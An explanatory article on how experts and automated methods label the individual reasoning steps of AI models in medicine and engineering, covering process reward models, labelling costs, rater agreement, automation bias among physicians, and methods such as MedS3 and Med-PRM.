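# Checking the reasoning steps of AI models in medicine and other expert fields when experts are scarce

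## Why checking every reasoning step is expensive in medicine and other expert fields

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning before they answer a medical, legal or engineering question. A doctor can compare the reasoning behind a proposed diagnosis with what she knows of the patient, and a developer can use it to train the model to reason better. But a model can reach a right answer through false statements, and in expert fields only a specialist can reliably tell which statements are false. Specialists have little time for this work and charge a lot for it.

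Take an invented case. A 34-year-old woman has been tired for months and has heavy periods. Her haemoglobin is 9.1 g/dL, her mean red-cell volume is 70 fL, and her ferritin, a protein that doctors measure to gauge the body's iron stores, is 6 µg/L. She has no other illness. What is the diagnosis? A model answers:

1. A haemoglobin of 9.1 g/dL is below the normal range for a woman, so she has anaemia.
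2. Her red cells are smaller than normal, which points to iron deficiency or thalassaemia.
3. Inflammation lowers ferritin, so a low value can mislead in someone with an inflammatory disease, but she has none.
4. A ferritin of 6 µg/L therefore means that her iron stores are empty.
5. Heavy periods account for the lost iron, and the diagnosis is iron-deficiency anaemia.

The diagnosis is right, but step 3 is false because inflammation raises ferritin. This patient has no inflammation, so the mistake does no harm here. In a man with rheumatoid arthritis, however, the same belief would make a ferritin of 60 look like evidence against iron deficiency when his iron stores may well be empty. Someone who checked only the diagnosis would never notice the mistake, and a careful reader without medical training probably wouldn't either, since step 3 reads as smoothly as the rest.

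The five lines are a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text in which a model sets out its reasoning before or with its answer. Each line is a step, a segment that a checker judges on its own, and a step label marks it as correct (1) or wrong (0). A physician would presumably label this trace 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, instead asked people to find the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect, which would give 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also works from the position of the first error, because "correct" can become ambiguous after it. This convention saves reading time, but in medicine it loses information about later steps such as 4 and 5, which are correct regardless of step 3.

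### From step labels to scores

Step labels matter mostly as training data. Specialists can't read every trace a model writes, so researchers use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new traces. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole trace, and developers usually train it on whether the final answer is right. In that training, the anaemia trace counts as a good example because its final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so it could learn that step 3 is bad.

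For a trace of K steps, let yᵢ be the label of step i and rᵢ the PRM's score for it, a number between 0 and 1 that one can read as the probability that the step is correct. Training makes the binary cross-entropy as small as possible, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives in this form:

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ], with i running from 1 to K

Suppose a PRM scores the five steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95. With labels 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.54. If the PRM had scored step 3 at 0.90, the loss would be 2.62, mostly from that step. Each term in the sum needs its own label yᵢ, so a PRM needs K labels per trace, while an ORM needs only one, which a computer can often supply.

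To compare whole traces, developers combine the step scores into one number, usually their minimum or their product. Here the minimum is 0.20 and the product is 0.15. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the product, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used the minimum, so a trace scores only as high as its worst step. The two methods can give very different results for long traces. A hundred steps that each score 0.99 have a minimum of 0.99 and a product of about 0.37. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, uses the same arithmetic to defend the product, arguing that if an argument needs all of its steps, a chain of a hundred steps that are each 99% reliable fails more often than it holds. That condition is doubtful for a medical trace, which may contain remarks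 that the conclusion does not need.

There is no settled way to combine the scores of individual steps into one score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) takes the product of the step scores for some process reward models (PRMs) and the minimum for others, depending on the kind of score the model produces. *SPARE* (2025) found that both the product and the minimum could do worse than an outcome reward model (ORM), and got its best results by using only the last step's score.

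With one score per trace, a developer can run best-of-N, which samples N traces for a question and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-N is usually compared with self-consistency, or majority voting, which samples many traces and returns the most frequent final answer without using a reward model. If 12 of 16 traces about the anaemic woman end in iron deficiency, self-consistency returns iron deficiency but doesn't indicate which of the 12 traces to show the doctor. A good PRM would pick one without the ferritin mistake.

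All of this depends on labels that people can agree on, and raw agreement is a poor measure of that, because two raters who call nearly everything correct will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for it. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that chance alone would give,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If observed agreement is 0.85 and chance agreement is 0.50, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. When Uesato and colleagues had raters check whole solutions with correct final answers for errors, the raters agreed 87% of the time but kappa was only 0.34, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.80.

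### Paid labellers in mathematics

Step checking began in mathematics, where researchers paid people to check solutions line by line. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and showed annotators each problem with a reference solution and the model's solution. Even at this level the work took skill. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required finding the first mistake in at least three of four solutions, and the researchers later discarded the labels of four of the 21, who disagreed too often with the others. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The team used only one dataset because recruiting annotators with the right expertise is so expensive up front.

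One study gives a first idea of what checking only final answers misses. Researchers trained one model only on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate solutions written by people. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. Among their right answers, however, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a false step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. This gap is suggestive at best because the raters disagreed about which solutions had false steps. The first model's figure would be 8% if both raters had to object and 32% if one objection were enough.

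However, Uesato and colleagues also found that their ORM, which had seen only final-answer labels, agreed better with human step labels than with the labels it was trained on. When they used it to choose among solutions, 4.4% of those with correct answers still contained false steps, close to the 3.5% they achieved with a PRM. They warn that this may be particular to the dataset, which is plausible because a wrong step in school arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, so final-answer labels carry a good deal of information about the steps. The ferritin mistake did not change the answer, so a final-answer label would not have revealed it.

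Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did the same on a much larger scale, with harder problems from the competition-mathematics set MATH. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or, in ambiguous cases, neutral, and the team trained the process reward model (PRM) only on steps up to the first wrong one. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more out of the labellers, the team showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a later simulation, this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful, but it requires an answer key to identify the wrong answers.

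On 500 test problems, with 1,860 sampled solutions for each, the process reward model (PRM) picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. The two models' training data also differed, since the ORM learned from roughly ten times as many solutions and the PRM from specially chosen ones. A smaller experiment removed these differences by training both kinds of model on identical solutions, with the large PRM standing in for the human labellers. Models trained on step labels did better at every training set size. The PRM also did better on recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams, scoring 72.9% to the ORM's 63.8%. All these percentages count right final answers, so the experiments show that step labels help a reward model find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions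 were sound throughout.

### Why mathematics is the easy case

In both projects a computer could grade the final answers, and a labeller could check most steps by working them out from the steps before. Mathematics also has formal proofs, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes as proofs checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI has made it much faster. In 2026 Anthropic's system turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

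The program verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to verify that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the main result. Checking the statement is still far less work than reading the proof's steps, because the computer checks every inference and the expert reads only the statement and its definitions, though the definitions sometimes run to thousands of lines.

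Nothing comparable exists for step 3 of the anaemia trace. People learned from measuring patients, not from axioms, that inflammation raises ferritin. A checker has to know this already, or find it in the literature and then judge whether it applies to this woman. A lawyer checking whether a precedent still binds faces much the same problem. Medical licensing exams have answer keys, and research has relied on them. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, found that evaluations concentrate on accuracy and that very few studies look at the reasoning.

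Collecting more final answers does not solve the problem either. Emadi proves, for a model of reasoning in which each step loses some information about earlier ones, that the information the final outcome carries about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that follow. Past a certain distance, learning whether the step was good from outcomes alone takes exponentially many examples. The alternative is to label the steps themselves, which Emadi says can be done by a human expert or a formal verifier, but only the expert is available in medicine.

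### What one reading costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer wants labels for 10,000 medical traces of 10 steps each, and that a physician takes one minute per step and charges $150 an hour. The labeling would take about 1,667 hours, roughly a working year for one physician, and cost $250,000. That covers only one reading of each step, with no second opinion for cases where experts disagree.

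The hourly rate is about right. Mercor's recruitment listing *Physician* gives an expected wage of about $128 an hour, which would lower the bill to $213,000. Mozibox's *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI* reports a median of $170 an hour for AI training and review work, though from only 34 self-reported jobs. Law can cost more, as recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, the same job would cost about $667,000.

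The assumption of one minute per step is the weaker one. A haematologist would spot the ferritin mistake in seconds, but she might need to spend some time consulting a guideline to check a claim about a rarely used drug. At an average of five minutes per step, the labels would cost $1.25 million. A developer who discards a fifth of the labels for quality control, as Uesato and colleagues did, would also have to pay for 12,500 traces to keep 10,000. Labelling a medical dataset the size of PRM800K, even at one minute per step and $150 an hour, would take more than 13,000 hours and cost $2 million.

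Costs like these explain why the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says the central challenge for PRMs is getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests how well PRMs detect errors in medical reasoning, also describes human annotation as costly and hard to scale.

Some developers try to reduce the amount of expert checking they need. They compute step labels from final answers, have a language model judge steps against medical texts and guidelines, plant errors in correct traces so that they know where the errors are, ask experts to write a reference solution once and reuse it for grading, or rely on a few hundred expert judgments. Others leave the steps unchecked and train their model on traces that a stronger model wrote. In this practice, called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and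 the model that imitates it is the student. Distillation needs hardly any expert time, but developers have to trust the teacher's steps.

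## How accurately specialists check steps

Every method of saving expert time relies on some expert judgments, as a starting point or as a test, so mistakes in those judgments carry over into whatever developers build on them. Researchers can measure these mistakes by giving several specialists the same steps and counting how often their labels agree, or by mixing in steps whose correct label they already know and counting how often a specialist labels them correctly. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three specialists can all miss the same false step.

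### Fifteen engineers label the same solutions

In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) built engineering problems from templates, short programs that write a question and its worked solution. The program computes every intermediate quantity (a "milestone"), so each has a known value. The researchers asked engineers to label model answers by hand to compare the automatic grading with human judgment.

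Five models, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each answered 60 problems, 12 from each of five branches of engineering. Fifteen engineers, three per branch, each labelled all 60 solutions from their own branch without seeing which model had written them. They marked every step as correct, correct by a different method from the reference solution, incorrect (with a type of error), or not a claim. They also marked every milestone, graded the final answer and judged whether the overall reasoning was sound.

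Three more rounds followed. First, the engineers wrote a reason for each of their 1,042 "incorrect" labels. Each engineer then labelled seven solutions a second time, blind. Finally, the 255 steps on which the engineers had disagreed were adjudicated blind.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Gull and colleagues had three engineers, so they used Fleiss' kappa, which has the same form but counts pairs of raters. A step scores 1 if all three engineers agree and 1/3 if they split two against one, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The observed agreement is the average of these scores. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of the labels, so if 90% of all labels were "correct" and 10% "incorrect", it would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

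Kappa was 0.966 for final answers, 0.880 for milestones and 0.781 for steps. Between an engineer's first and second labels, Cohen's kappa was 0.828.

Specialists probably agree less when they check smaller parts of a solution, because they have more to decide. To check a final answer, an engineer compares a number or short phrase with a known one. A milestone also has a known value, but the engineer has to find it in the solution, perhaps in different units of measurement. A step often has no single counterpart in the reference solution. Suppose a model computes a pressure wrongly in step 2, then uses it in the right formula in step 4. One engineer might mark only step 2 as incorrect and another might mark both, even if they understand the problem equally well. They may also disagree about whether coarse rounding is an error, or whether a line that restates a formula makes a claim.

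Some of the drop may come from kappa itself, which is low when nearly all labels are the same. The three electrical engineers who voted on the templates approved nearly every one and agreed on 90% of them, but their kappa was only 0.365. Step labels may have the same problem, because most steps in a good model's solution are correct.

Engineers agreed with their own earlier labels (kappa 0.828) only slightly more than with their colleagues' labels (kappa 0.781), which suggests that much of the disagreement between engineers comes from inconsistency rather than differences of opinion. The comparison is rough because the two kappas are different statistics and one of them is based on seven solutions per engineer.

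A kappa of 0.781 also doesn't show where the engineers disagreed. If all three had always objected to the same steps, their 1,042 "incorrect" labels would cover about 350 steps. They disagreed on 255 steps, which is a lot by comparison, even if some of the disputes were about something else, such as whether a line made a claim. Engineers seem to agree easily when a step is sound, but much less easily on which doubtful steps are wrong.

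The main limitation for medicine is that the engineers found almost only calculation slips, which made up 175 of the 178 incorrect steps behind correct final answers. Conceptual errors like the ferritin mistake were rare, so Gull and colleagues inserted 60 of them into error-free solutions. In one, a step defines the hydraulic radius of a channel as the wetted perimeter divided by the flow area, but then correctly divides the area by the perimeter and gets the right number. Four language models caught between 13% and 37% of these conceptual errors, compared with 72% to 87% of planted arithmetic slips. Only models took this test, so it is unknown how many of the 60 errors an engineer would catch.

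### Hidden items with known answers

A hidden known-answer item looks to the checker like any other item in the batch, but the researchers know its correct label. Gull and colleagues used such items when they asked engineers to certify the templates. Each engineer received the 30 templates of one branch mixed with four that contained a planted defect, such as multiplying by 100 instead of 1,000 to convert kilopascals to pascals. The engineers knew that some items were planted, but not which. For every template, they had to solve one problem by hand and enter their answer before the software showed the worked solution.

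All fifteen engineers rejected all four of their planted defects, but these were all wrong numbers, which someone who has just worked out the answer is likely to notice. The engineers also found faults that models had missed. Three language models had screened the 150 templates beforehand and, after revisions, passed 147. In the first round, 15 of those 147 were each rejected by most of the engineers assigned to them.

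Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result with harder material in *DeepFact*. They studied reports that an AI agent writes after searching the scientific literature. The checker is given single sentences from these reports, rather than steps in a reasoning trace, and has to find out whether the literature as a whole supports each one. In a pilot, checking one difficult sentence could take hours.

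The checkers were PhD students who had published in the relevant field. Each student wrote six research questions, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking. They labelled about 40 sentences per report as supported, inconclusive or contradicted. About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers, and the students knew they had to pass such tests to receive full pay.

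Most of the hidden items were false. The researchers made these by taking real sentences from reports and introducing errors of the kinds they had seen AI agents make, such as reversing cause and effect, attaching the wrong citation or dropping a qualifier. This takes little expertise because the person making the change only has to confirm that it introduced an error. For the true items, the researchers chose narrow claims with an explicit citation, such as a single statistic. They had a language model check each claim against the cited source, then checked it themselves. About a month after the labelling, the students saw the items and how the researchers had made them, and agreed with 99.3% of the intended labels.

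Working alone, the students labelled 60.8% of the hidden items correctly (87 of 143), while reporting high confidence. Someone who rejected every sentence without reading it would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 were false. If "inconclusive" and "contradicted" both count as rejections, as they do in the paper's later comparisons, the students must have accepted at least 33 false sentences as true. However, the test set contains 15 reports at three per student, which implies only five students.

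Huang and colleagues conclude that labels in such fields should stay open to challenge. In their procedure, an AI agent checks the same sentences and must submit a verdict with evidence wherever it disagrees with the current label. The expert compares this with the reasoning behind the current label and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger. The process then repeats with a better agent. Over three rounds, accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the first labelling, because experts had fewer disagreements to settle each time.

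The first of these rounds shows how the gain came about. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report correspond to these counts for the 143 hidden items:

| Expert's first label | Agent's verdict | Expert's label afterwards | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 |
| wrong | right | right | 32 |
| right | wrong | right | 19 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
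| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |

The agent corrected the experts 32 times and misled them four times. On the 23 items where the expert was right and the agent was wrong, the experts usually kept their answer. But none of the 16 items that both got wrong was corrected in that round. The procedure relies on disagreement to find errors, so an error that the expert and the agent share remains until a different agent avoids it. Some of the improvement may also have come from the students reviewing the same sentences a second time, since no comparison group did so without an agent.

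Checking medical reasoning probably falls between these two studies in difficulty. A haematologist would not need hours to spot the ferritin mistake, but to check a claim about a rare drug interaction, she would have to do much the same work as Huang and colleagues' students.

### Physicians who read flawed advice

The students began with only the AI-written sentence and no verdict on it. A physician checking a trace reads a complete, confident argument for a conclusion, and reading it can distort her judgment. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

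*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, measured automation bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

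The group with accurate advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with accurate advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference on the other three would be about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the ChatGPT advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

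The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot separate two possible effects. Flawed advice may have led physicians away from diagnoses they would otherwise have reached, or they may simply have lacked the help that the other group got. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes evidence that wrong advice does mislead. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline.

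The closest thing to a replication is a second trial from the same team. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. The trial tested a way to reduce the harm from flawed advice, but it could not measure that harm again because both groups saw the advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

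Studies of breast imaging suggest that experience only partly protects specialists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The misleading suggestions gave only a category, with no argument. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases with a sound risk estimate and 67.3% with a deliberately wrong one, while the advanced residents' diagnostic accuracy held steady.

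*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently prevent this. But written-out reasoning can help. In a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists diagnosed most accurately when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning helps because it gives readers more places to notice an error.

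None of these physicians had the job of labelling steps. Someone paid to find errors may read more suspiciously than someone trying to diagnose a patient in twelve minutes. But the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trials could ignore the advice, while a checker has to read every line of the trace. It seems safer to assume that a checker who reads the trace before forming her own view will accept some false steps that she would have rejected if asked about them without seeing the trace.

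### Why experts mislabel steps, and what helps

Sometimes an expert label looks wrong only because the field is divided. Guidelines differ, for example, on how low ferritin must be for a diagnosis of iron deficiency, so a step that applies one cut-off may be correct to one haematologist and incorrect to another. More time or further checking won't settle their disagreement. Signs of such a split are that each expert repeats her own label on a second reading and gives a reason that the other understands but does not share. A developer can state in the instructions which guideline to use, or record the split and leave the step out of the training data. Written reasons like those that Gull and colleagues collected help because they show whether two experts disagree about the medicine or only about what counts as an error.

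Fatigue and lack of time instead lead experts to contradict their own earlier labels. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that checkers concentrated well on the first few claims and then got worse. They also noticed that checkers were slower and less reliable when they moved even slightly outside their speciality, from one branch of language-model research to another. Shorter batches, fewer claims and a close match between checker and topic should help. Huang and colleagues selected the claims that mattered most to a report's argument or that a model had flagged as doubtful. Hidden items spread through a session can show when a checker's attention starts to slip.

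Extra readers also reduce errors from fatigue, as long as their lapses are independent. If each of three readers misses a false step 10% of the time, a majority vote misses it only 2.8% of the time. This requires the readers to work separately. In the pilot, second readers who knew the topic slightly less well often deferred to the first reader, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

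Voting helps much less when the text itself misleads the readers. A false sentence that sounds right to one haematologist probably sounds right to others, so the majority may miss the error nearly as often as a single reader would. Measures of agreement can't detect these shared mistakes, because the readers' labels match. Hidden test items with planted errors can detect them, provided that the planted errors are as plausible as the real ones. For example, a wrong unit conversion is easier to spot than a reversed fact about ferritin.

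The remedy for misleading text is for the expert to form her own view, or see contrary evidence, before she settles on a label. The evidence can come from an AI agent assigned to argue against the current label, as in Huang and colleagues' procedure. The traffic light from the 2026 trial takes fewer resources but depends on other models detecting the error, and the models that Gull and colleagues tested missed most of the misstated rules. In the same study, engineers solved each problem before seeing the solution, which took more time but did not depend on a model.

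To catch the ferritin mistake in step 3 of the anaemia trace, a physician would have to answer whether inflammation raises or lowers ferritin before she sees what the model wrote. Solving the case first would not be enough. If she had already diagnosed iron-deficiency anaemia, seeing the same diagnosis at the end of the trace might well make her read step 3 less carefully. The engineers in Gull and colleagues' study also nearly always judged the reasoning sound when the final answer was right, though they may have been correct to do so, because so few right answers had conceptual errors behind them.

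## Step labels from final answers and from retrieved medical texts

A developer who cannot afford physicians can use existing written medical knowledge to label reasoning steps. Exam questions come with answer keys, so a computer can test whether a step tends to lead to the right answer. A language model can also look up the facts a physician would use in textbooks and guidelines, and compare the step against them. Both methods can label thousands of steps for very little money, but they miss some false steps.

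### Labelling a step by what follows it

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled steps in mathematics by sampling what could come after them. To label step 3 of a trace, a model reads the question and steps 1 to 3 and then finishes the solution several times. A computer compares each final answer with the answer key. Let a* be the known answer, N the number of continuations and aⱼ the final answer of continuation j. There are two common ways to turn these answers into a label for step i:

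hard label: yᵢ = 1 if aⱼ = a* for at least one j, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise

soft label: yᵢ = (number of continuations with aⱼ = a*) / N

If two of eight continuations reach the known answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

The hard label assumes that a partial solution is correct if any continuation from it succeeds, an assumption that *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) makes explicit. If that holds, a computer can find the first error without testing every step. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any succeeds, the first error must be in the second half, and if none does, it must be in the first half. The computer then repeats the test from the middle of the half that contains the error until it finds the step. For a 16-step solution, this takes about four tests instead of 16.

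The assumption is reasonable when the answer is a number, because a false step rarely leads to the right number by accident. It is much weaker for multiple-choice questions, which make up most medical exams. Suppose a question is so hard for the model that even a sound step leads to the right answer in only 10% of continuations. The chance that eight continuations all miss is 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the hard label marks this sound step as wrong 43% of the time. Now suppose that after a false step the model picks one of four options at random. The chance that at least one of eight guesses is right is 1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90, so the false step passes 90% of the time.

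Soft labels don't solve this problem. In the same example, they average 0.10 for the sound step and 0.25 for the false one, so the false step scores higher. More sampling doesn't solve it either. With 32 continuations, hard labels mark the sound step as wrong only 3% of the time, but they almost always mark the false step as correct.

The ferritin mistake in the anaemia trace is labelled correct even without any guessing. A model that wrongly treats inflammation as lowering ferritin will still diagnose iron deficiency in this woman, so nearly every continuation from step 3 reaches the right answer. The step therefore gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label close to 1.

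Sampled continuations estimate how likely a model is to succeed from a given point, but a process reward model (PRM) is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch is the underlying problem. They trained PRMs on three kinds of labels and tested how well each PRM found the first error in mathematical solutions that people had checked. The F1 score is high only if a PRM both locates the errors in flawed solutions and accepts the sound ones. The PRM trained on continuation labels scored 40.1, and the one trained on a model judge's labels for the same 860,000 solutions scored 46.5. The PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K scored 56.5, with less than a third as many examples.

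When the same PRMs each picked one of eight solutions, the order reversed. The PRM trained on continuation labels picked a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. Majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. A PRM can do well on best-of-N tests by recognising solutions that end correctly, even if it misses false steps. This matters for medicine because most published results there come from such tests.

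*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared continuation labels with human labels for 3,400 mathematical solutions to find where the wrong labels occur. The continuation labels failed sound steps mostly on questions the sampling model could rarely solve. They also passed some false steps. With a strong sampling model, this happened mainly on questions it usually solved, because it could correct the mistake later and still reach the right answer. A better sampling model therefore fails fewer sound steps but may pass more false ones.

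Ding and colleagues correct for difficulty by dividing a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question, capping the result at 1. A step that leads to the right answer 10% of the time scores 1 if the model solves the question 10% of the time. The correction would not help with the guessing example above, because the false step, with its 25% success rate, would also score 1. Ding and colleagues' PRM reached an F1 of 59.1 on the benchmark that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used.

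### MedS3 and its tree of steps

*MedS3* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used sampled answers to label medical reasoning. The questions, about 8,000 in all, came from 16 datasets covering exams, diagnosis, drug information and other tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, generated both the reasoning traces and the sampled answers, so the method needed neither physicians nor a larger model.

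The traces grow as a tree. Each node is one step, its children are alternative next steps, and a path from the root to an end point is a complete trace. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search chooses which branches to extend by repeating four operations:

1. Select a step to continue from. The search picks the step with the highest v + 2√(ln m / n), where v is the step's value, n is how often the search has visited it and m is how often it has visited the step before. This favours steps that look promising or that the search has neglected.
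2. Write several alternative next steps. If the selected step already has a value of 0.9 or more, the model writes the rest of the solution at once.
3. Estimate the value of a new step. The model reads the trace so far and answers several times without any further reasoning. The value is the share of right answers. If the model answers C, D, E, C and E, and the right answer is C, the value is 0.4.
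4. Update the earlier steps on the path. Each takes the average of its old value and the mean value of its children, weighted by visits. A step with a value of 0.2 whose only child has a value of 0.4 moves up to 0.3.

The search ends when it has found more than three right answers, or after a set number of attempts without any.

Asking the model for an immediate answer takes less compute than sampling full continuations, but it probably leads to more guessing. The estimates also become rougher at later steps, because the model gives 15/k answers at step k, with a minimum of three. It gives 15 at the first step and only three from the fifth step on. If each answer from a sound step has a 10% chance of being correct, all three will be wrong 73% of the time, and the step will get an initial value of zero. Later updates can raise that value only if the search returns to that branch.

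In the 2025 version of MedS3, a step's value served directly as its soft label. For the final version, published in 2026, Jiang and colleagues wanted to catch false steps in traces that still reach the right answer, so their new label also depends on the values before and after the step. With vᵢ for the value of step i, and ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up to a whole number,

yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ − max(0, vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁)⌉ if vᵢ is lower than vᵢ₋₁

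yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ⌉ otherwise

Suppose the value falls from 0.8 to 0.3 at some step and then to 0.2 at the next. The formula gives 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which rounds up to 0, so the step counts as wrong. An ordinary hard label would be 1, because some sampled answers were right. If the value returns to 0.8 at the next step, there is no penalty and the label is 1. Jiang and colleagues intended this to avoid punishing a model for changing course and recovering.

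This label catches more errors than a plain hard label, but only errors that lower the chance of a right answer. After the ferritin mistake, the value would stay about the same, so the label would still be 1. A false step that the model corrects in its next step also gets a 1. When each value comes from as few as three answers, it can fall by chance after a sound step.

The new label improved final answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.0% accuracy across eleven benchmarks. Two rounds of search and training raised this to 68.4%, and using the PRM to choose among 32 traces raised it to 73.1%. The same selection with a PRM trained on hard labels reached only 70.0%. To assess the reasoning itself, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o score the outputs for medical reasonableness, coherence and explainability, and MedS3 scored higher than three other small models. They do not report having physicians check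 the step labels.

### Med-PRM and its retrieved documents

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) replaced sampled answers with a model judge that can consult medical texts. They started with 10,178 training questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, and added 500 from each of three other datasets. A language model wrote 16 traces for each question. The researchers kept only traces with three to nine steps, and limited how many had right answers so that these would not dominate.

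For each question, a program then searched four collections for relevant passages: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, the medical reference StatPearls and texts on rare diseases. Its query was the question plus a trace that had reached the right answer. It took the 100 best matches from each collection, and a second program ranked these 400 passages and kept 32.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each step 1 or 0, using the passages, the question, the correct answer and the trace. Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a PRM on these labels. The PRM's input also includes the passages, cut to 3,072 tokens (perhaps 2,300 words), but not the correct answer, which nobody would have when using the system.

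At test time, a model writes up to 64 traces for a question, and each trace gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. Yun and colleagues selected answers in two ways. Best-of-N takes the answer from the highest-scoring trace, and a weighted vote returns the answer whose traces have the highest total score. If three traces that end in thalassaemia score 0.2 each and one that ends in iron deficiency scores 0.9, the weighted vote returns iron deficiency, while an ordinary vote would return thalassaemia.

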